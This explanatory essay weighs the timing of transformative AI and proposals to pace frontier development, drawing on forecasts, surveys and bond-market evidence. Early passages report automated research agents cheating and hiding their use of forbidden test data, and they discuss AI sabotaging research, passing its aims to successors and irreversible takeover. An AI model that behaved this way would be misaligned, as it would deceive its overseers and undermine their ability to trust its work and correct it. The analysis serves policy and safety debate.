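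If all safety research became this cheap, a month of delay could soon allow far more preparation than it does now. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had public tests. Even on these problems, they caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide the use of forbidden test data. Many of the hardest questions, such as whether a system more capable than its overseers is deceiving them, have no agreed test, so somebody has to judge whether the research is good.

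AI systems are still poor judges of research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. They estimate that another human expert would agree with the final labels 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, a result that random guessing would match about once in 25 tries. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested models on 327 machine-learning research proposals, and the models approved about 65 percent of the unsound ones. Stricter instructions reduced this to about 15 percent, but a combined score for sound and unsound proposals rose only from 49 to 57 percent, so the models had probably also begun to reject many sound proposals.

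*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how such errors could lead to disaster even if no AI system deliberately sabotages the work. The automated researchers produce a convincing but flawed argument that the next system is safe, neither they nor the people checking them notice the flaw, and the developers go ahead with false confidence. Under the waiting rule, people would launch too early, because their estimate of the launch risk would fall year by year while the true risk stayed high. Extra time is therefore worth most if people spend part of it developing better ways to check research.

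The same agents can also speed up the work that makes AI more powerful. A review of the evidence on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, though as of August 2026 Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent acceleration in capabilities. If safety and capability research both became ten times faster, each month would bring more preparation but also more danger. The balance would improve only if someone directed the new labour towards safety, which is the aim of the 2026 pacing proposals.

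### What the pacing proposals would use the time for

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this, but does not ask any company to slow down yet. Its signers fear AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". In an interview quoted by Axios, Altman suggested using the time to let society "harden around some of these new capability levels". In practice, that could mean repairing software before more people have access to AI that can break into it.

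A week later, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, offered more detail in *How to pace the US frontier*. Its plan begins with a temporary halt, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies could later resume training under limits. For example, they might have to use 70 percent of their computing power for customers, 25 percent for safety research and 5 percent for making AI more capable. They would have to publish the safety research, so a company that secretly used that share to improve its products would pay for the work alone and give the results to its competitors. Alternatively, companies could be allowed to use a model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. That would delay any chance for the model to sabotage the research or pass its aims on to its successor.

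The AI Futures Project would ideally limit the risk itself, with independent assessors inside each company. For example, it suggests allowing each of three companies an average risk of about 1 percent a month of an irreversible AI takeover. Across the three companies, this comes to about 40 percent over 17 months, so a slower transition would need a stricter monthly limit. The group acknowledges that the figure is enormous. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

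The group is confident that serious pacing should begin once companies would rather lose all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether pacing should start sooner. Like Bostrom, they think extra time is most valuable late in the process, when more capable AI can help with research and government. By this standard, a fixed limit on computing power is a poor option because most of the time it gains comes early.

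*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended plan, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan is also meant to spread power over AI across more companies and countries. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5 percent of existing ones and inspect each other's data centres. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares this to arms control, since it would let each country take its time without fearing that the other was racing ahead.

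In the mid-2030s both countries would stop advancing AI once it was about as capable as the most brilliant people. Billions of copies would work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while other AI systems and human staff watched them for signs of trouble. The copies would also work on medicine, and their output would fund an income for everyone. The plan limits the pause to about ten years because, in a much longer one, the treaty might collapse or the hidden 1.5 percent of chips might eventually be enough to build a dangerous system. Alexander reports that the group expects the latter to take more than a decade.

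Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would use a pause to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that anyone alive can solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods and the enhanced people would have to grow up or undergo treatment before doing the research. A two-year pause would therefore do little for Yudkowsky and Soares, though it could be very valuable to someone who relies on automated research. In an online discussion of the 2040 plan, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, warned that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

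IFP proposes conditional pacing, in which a government would first decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, they would be given incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to spreading the use of existing AI, making further automation safer, or protecting society from its effects. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. In the meantime, IFP wants the government to prepare, for instance by giving its AI testing centre at least $84 million a year and building a data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify.

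People can support a conditional rule without agreeing on a timeline. Someone who expects full automation in 2045 can accept a threshold that a colleague expects companies to cross in 2028. The date still matters because the measuring equipment and the officials have to be in place before anyone crosses the threshold, which leaves about two years to prepare if the colleague is right.

### How a pause can backfire

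A pause could make the later transition faster and more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the 2040 plan restrains software but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

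The AI Futures Project proposes putting each country's data centres where its rival could destroy them if the country cheated. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out such an attack. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also discourage a country from destroying its rival's data centres. To stop the rival recovering quickly, it would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots on which most of the economy would by then depend. Forethought leans towards capping the number of chips at first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that seemed safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

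No experiment supports the fivefold estimate, and how much the stockpile matters depends on the danger without a pause. Someone who thinks an unrestrained transition is 99 percent likely to kill everyone has little reason to think a faster one would be worse, but for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects a gradual transition, the stockpile could cause the explosion that the treaty was supposed to prevent. The same build-up was a benefit in Gan's model only because speed added no danger there. A short pause in one country would leave a much smaller stockpile than a ten-year treaty.

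Better software creates a similar problem even if nobody builds more chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth could need anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years. Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power could work for at least a few years but might not last for decades.

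In the LessWrong discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic thought the 2040 plan did too little about this problem and wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing new ideas. Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant noted that if Chinese and American officials both learned of a very efficient method, either government could use it in secret.

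The work might also move to countries that don't pause. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. The United States could therefore pause alone for about a year before losing its lead. Racing ahead doesn't secure the lead either if American companies can't protect their models from theft, and a pause would give them time to improve security.

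China might also choose to slow down. Carlsmith imagines a country that would face a 50 percent risk of extinction if it built superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival did, and 10 percent if both went slowly. The country has good reason to do whatever it expects its rival to do. If both countries saw their choices this way, each could make a race more likely by assuming that the other would never agree to slow down. The example shows that a race is not inevitable, but real governments may not believe the risk is close to 50 percent.

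Past agreements provide some evidence of how long cooperation lasts. As Alexander notes, the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, though Russia and the United States let the last one lapse in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. None of these agreements required countries to give up a technology that might make them many times richer. Enforcing a pause could also give a few actors too much power. Carlsmith worries most about this when one country uses military supremacy to impose a pause on others, or when all development moves into a single international project. He worries less about ordinary national regulation, since an agency can forbid an unsafe aircraft without building aircraft itself.

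People who call for preparation may lose public attention if the danger doesn't arrive when expected. Many people know the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, as a prediction, although its authors meant it as an illustration. Ord expects some of them to call it discredited if 2027 passes quietly, and people who then warned about 2035 could find it harder to get others to listen. So far, AI has received serious attention despite missed dates, and the July statement came after years of conflicting forecasts. A successful pause might still be hard to defend, because it could seem less necessary the longer it prevented disaster.

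## What surveys and market prices show

Polls suggest that most Americans want AI to advance more slowly, which would make a long pause easier to defend. Market prices give rougher evidence of when investors expect transformative AI to arrive. Neither is enough to decide whether the timing should matter, because the public could be wrong about what a delay would achieve and investors could be wrong about the date.

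### Faster or slower

The main survey of how fast AI researchers want the field to move, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), is now three years old. It continued a series that Katja Grace and colleagues began in 2016. In October 2023 the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, or 15 percent of those with working addresses. The organisers asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, including 5 percent who chose much slower, 27 percent chose the current speed, and 38 percent chose faster progress, including 16 percent who chose much faster.

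Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes one of the main practical objections to slowing down, that rivals would carry on, yet only about a third preferred a slower pace. "Current speed" meant the speed in 2023, so the answers may not apply to the pace in 2026.

In the same survey, median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. A respondent could give these answers and still want faster progress. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but doubts that waiting makes it safer has little reason to want a slower pace, and may want more safety research at any pace.

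*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had special access to the future, which hides how uncertain and divided they are. In the paper's own survey of 4,260 researchers, conducted in summer 2024, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. When asked for their biggest worry, only 3 percent named existential risk. That doesn't contradict the earlier estimates, because a person can see a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about criminals using AI next year. The objection applies less to the question about speed, which asked mainly for a preference rather than a prediction.

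O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77 percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Respondents were choosing between two research goals, so the result doesn't show that 77 percent want AGI to come later.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that people inside the AI companies continued to call for restraint after the July statement on pacing. Because these people chose to speak, their calls can't show how opinion among researchers in general has moved since 2023.

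The American public is much less divided. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, 2 percent thought it too slow and 16 percent were unsure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the share who think AI is moving too fast at 71 percent (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* put it at 49 percent in 2023. Opinion has probably shifted towards caution, but the three pollsters used different questionnaires, so their results can't show by how much.

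People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of what they say, which could inflate support for slowing AI down. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a paper based on the AIMS survey, accounted for this tendency and still found substantial majorities in favour of campaigns and regulations to slow AI development.

It's less clear what people mean by "too quickly". The Pew question didn't mention transformative AI or any date, and respondents may have been thinking of their jobs or their privacy. In the same survey, 71 percent expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Many may feel that AI is advancing faster than the rules for it, in which case better rules would satisfy them as much as a later date. People are also using AI more despite the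 complaint. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, though one person giving up chatbots would do almost nothing to change the pace.

Among Americans under 30, 48 percent expect AI to harm society over the next twenty years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. This difference fits Bostrom's models, in which the young have more to lose from an early launch than the old. But few respondents were likely weighing the risk of extinction against a cure for ageing. Young people also have more of their working lives ahead of them, so a fear of losing work would produce the same pattern.

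### Telling people a different date

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested more directly whether people care about the date, in an experiment with 2,440 US adults summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned each person either to a control group or to a message that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. They then measured concern about job losses and support for a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

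An earlier date, even one 34 years earlier, generally increased neither concern nor support for any of the policies. Menon and Zhang also compared the control group with the combined three groups that had read a message. The people who had read a message were more worried about unemployment, but their policy preferences were the same.

The abstract gives no effect sizes, but the sample size limits what the experiment could have detected. Four equal groups would have had about 610 people each. A standard comparison of two such groups would usually detect a difference of 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, but could easily miss one of 3 points. Participants may also have doubted the date they read. Someone who already expected AI to take jobs within five years might still have expected that after reading a questionnaire that mentioned 2060.

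The result fits a wider failure to find strong effects of distance in time. Construal-level theory, an influential idea in psychology, holds that people think more abstractly about distant events than near ones. The original study found a very large effect of distance in time, 0.92 standard deviations. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, a replication across many laboratories, found an effect of 0.08. The replication measured how abstractly people think, not how much they worry, so it supports Menon and Zhang's result only indirectly.

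If the finding holds for other dangers, campaigners who convince the public that AI will arrive in 2030 instead of 2060 may gain little support for their policies. The finding may not hold for existential risk, since the experiment covered only jobs. Officials and companies may also respond differently from the public, because they have budgets and deadlines to plan around.

### What economists recommend

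Economists who advise governments on long-term projects have to choose a discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts about this rate and the terms of the Ramsey formula. In the working-paper version, the average recommended rate was 2.27 percent a year, and individual answers ranged from 0 to 10 percent. At 10 percent, a benefit fifty years away keeps less than 1 percent of its value.

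Despite this range, more than three quarters of the experts found the median rate of 2 percent acceptable, possibly for different reasons. One might discount only because they expect people to grow richer, while another might expect slower growth but give later wellbeing less weight.

Pure time preference is the part of the discount rate that bears on whether a date matters in itself, and the experts were especially divided about it. Their most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the average was 1.1 percent, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). At the median rate, the same gain in wellbeing would count for 78 percent as much in 2085 as in 2035, so a fifty-year wait would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of obtaining the gain from 70 to 90 percent. At the average rate, the later gain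 would count for 58 percent as much, and even raising the chance from 70 percent to certainty would not justify the wait.

The experts were recommending a rate, and they said that ethical considerations should count for more in setting it than observed behaviour, although most wanted both to play a part. The survey therefore shows what economists think societies should do, but it is weak evidence of how much people actually care when something happens.

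Wording is a problem for any survey on such remote questions. *Thousands of AI Authors* cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was worded, and were much lower when it included examples of other unlikely events. The difference between 0.5 and 1.1 percent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a slightly different question would have changed it.

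### The interest-rate test

Market prices give some evidence of what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

They reach the same conclusion whether AI goes well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future income. People who expect to be dead in twenty years have little reason to save either. With fewer savers and more borrowers, lenders can charge more. One can write this by adding a term to the Ramsey formula:

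r = δ + ηg + h

Here r is the real interest rate and h is the yearly chance of extinction. If η is 1, expecting growth of 10 percent a year instead of 2 adds 8 percentage points to the rate. A 3 percent yearly chance of extinction adds about 3 points.

The effect also depends on how soon people expect the change. Suppose government bonds would yield 2 percent a year after inflation if nobody expected transformative AI. If investors come to believe there is a 50 percent chance that a bond's repayment will be worthless to them, either because everyone is dead or because everyone already has all they want, they will pay half as much for the bond, and its yield will rise.

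| Chance that the repayment will be worthless | Yield on a 10-year bond | Yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |

The test is therefore good at detecting a widespread belief that everything will change within ten years, but poor at detecting a belief in slower change. A one in four chance spread over thirty years adds only one percentage point, which many ordinary events could hide.

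Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a post on the EA Forum, when real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. To explain the low rates, they suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

A later version of the paper also tests whether real rates follow growth. It compares countries and finds higher medium-term real rates where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out faster, according to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026). Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship. The comparison supports only the part of the argument about growth, because no country's history shows how rates behave when investors expect everyone to die.

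### Why the test might miss the belief

Few investors may believe in short timelines, and those who do may not have enough money to move the price of government debt. In theory, a small group that knows better can profit until prices are right, but its bet can lose money first. A trader who expects rates to rise can borrow a 30-year bond, sell it for $100 and plan to buy it back later for less. If investors become convinced and the bond's yield rises from 2 to 4.4 percent, its price will fall to about $50 and the trader will make about $50. But if the yield first falls to 1 percent, the price will rise to about $134, and the trader may have to give up at a loss before anyone is convinced.

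The bet pays only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. If extinction comes without warning, the trader collects nothing, and if AI makes everyone rich, the winnings hardly matter. Believers could avoid this problem by borrowing and spending now, which benefits them even if no one else is convinced. But few people can borrow large sums for thirty years, and those who do will be left with the debt if they are wrong.

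Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that richer people get less from each extra dollar, which is plausible if growth means more of the same clothes and cars. But if it means a new and expensive treatment for ageing, people may want to save more to afford it, which would push rates down.

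Extra saving does not necessarily lower interest rates, however. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and accept lower returns on productive investments to do so. In the model, interest rates can rise well before any breakthrough.

These objections weaken the argument that low interest rates imply long timelines, but they don't refute it. If most large investors saw an even chance of extinction or extreme abundance within ten years, a ten-year real rate anywhere near 2 percent would be hard to explain. Low rates are therefore good evidence that the people who hold most of the money don't believe this. They are also evidence about AI itself only if investors know more about it than AI experts and superforecasters do. Both groups underestimated recent progress,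 but there is little reason to think bond traders know more.

Corporate spending on AI suggests higher expectations. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that this spending by large technology companies, together with industry forecasts, implies that people expect high economic growth but are very uncertain about it. The companies may be wrong, or may be spending mainly to keep up with one another.

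An interest rate also can't show whether investors want AI to come sooner, because hope of abundance and fear of extinction both raise it. The rate could be equally high whether investors welcomed or dreaded AI arriving in 2035.

### Bond yields when new models appear

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They followed yields for 30 trading days before and after each date. If investors had become more confident of either rapid growth or extinction, yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, which measure real rates more directly, also fell.

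To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. Over a six-week window (15 trading days on either side of each date), falls as large as the real ones were rare, with a p-value of 0.039 after correcting for testing many bonds at once. A second test, which kept the release dates but shifted the yield data forwards and backwards in time, gave a p-value of 0.080. Over a twelve-week window, the p-values were 0.132 and 0.150. The evidence for a fall is therefore moderately strong over six weeks and weak over twelve.

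Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how the median forecast for general AI changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 17 releases the forecast moved earlier, and for 13 it moved later. Yields showed a clear fall only around the releases where the forecast moved earlier. This pattern held when they left out any one, two or three releases. They also compared it with the effects of central bank meetings, economic data and technology conferences. These results are a good reason to think that investors respond to news about the speed of AI progress.

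The response is puzzling because it goes the wrong way. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points, if η is 2, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.098 points. Both figures are implausibly large if they accumulate. Thirty such releases would take about 1.5 percentage points off expected yearly growth, and it's odd that good news about AI would make investors so much gloomier about the economy.

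Andrews and Farboodi discuss several ways yields could fall while investors expect faster growth. AI may enrich people who own shares and leave less for the people whose savings set the price of safe bonds. The gains may go to wealthy households that save much of what they receive. Or AI may improve the government's finances, which makes its debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether falling yields must mean that investors expect slower growth.

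The asset manager PIMCO accepts a version of this. Its *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* suggests that AI could lower real rates over the medium term even if it eventually raises growth. It mentions better expectations for government finances and precautionary saving, which rises when people are less sure of their future income. Andrews and Farboodi, however, found little sign that uncertainty explains the falls. PIMCO adds that AI could reduce the extra return investors demand for long-term lending. If any of these effects is large, low long-term rates are compatible with a widespread expectation of transformative AI, which makes the interest-rate test much weaker.

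Who receives the gains may matter too. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren compared releases of open models, which anyone can download, with releases of closed models, which a company keeps to itself. Yields fell around closed releases, as in Andrews and Farboodi's study, but rose around open ones. This would make sense if investors thought that open models would spread the gains more widely and so raise most people's future consumption. The evidence for the difference is still thin. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open during those years, their overall results barely changed.
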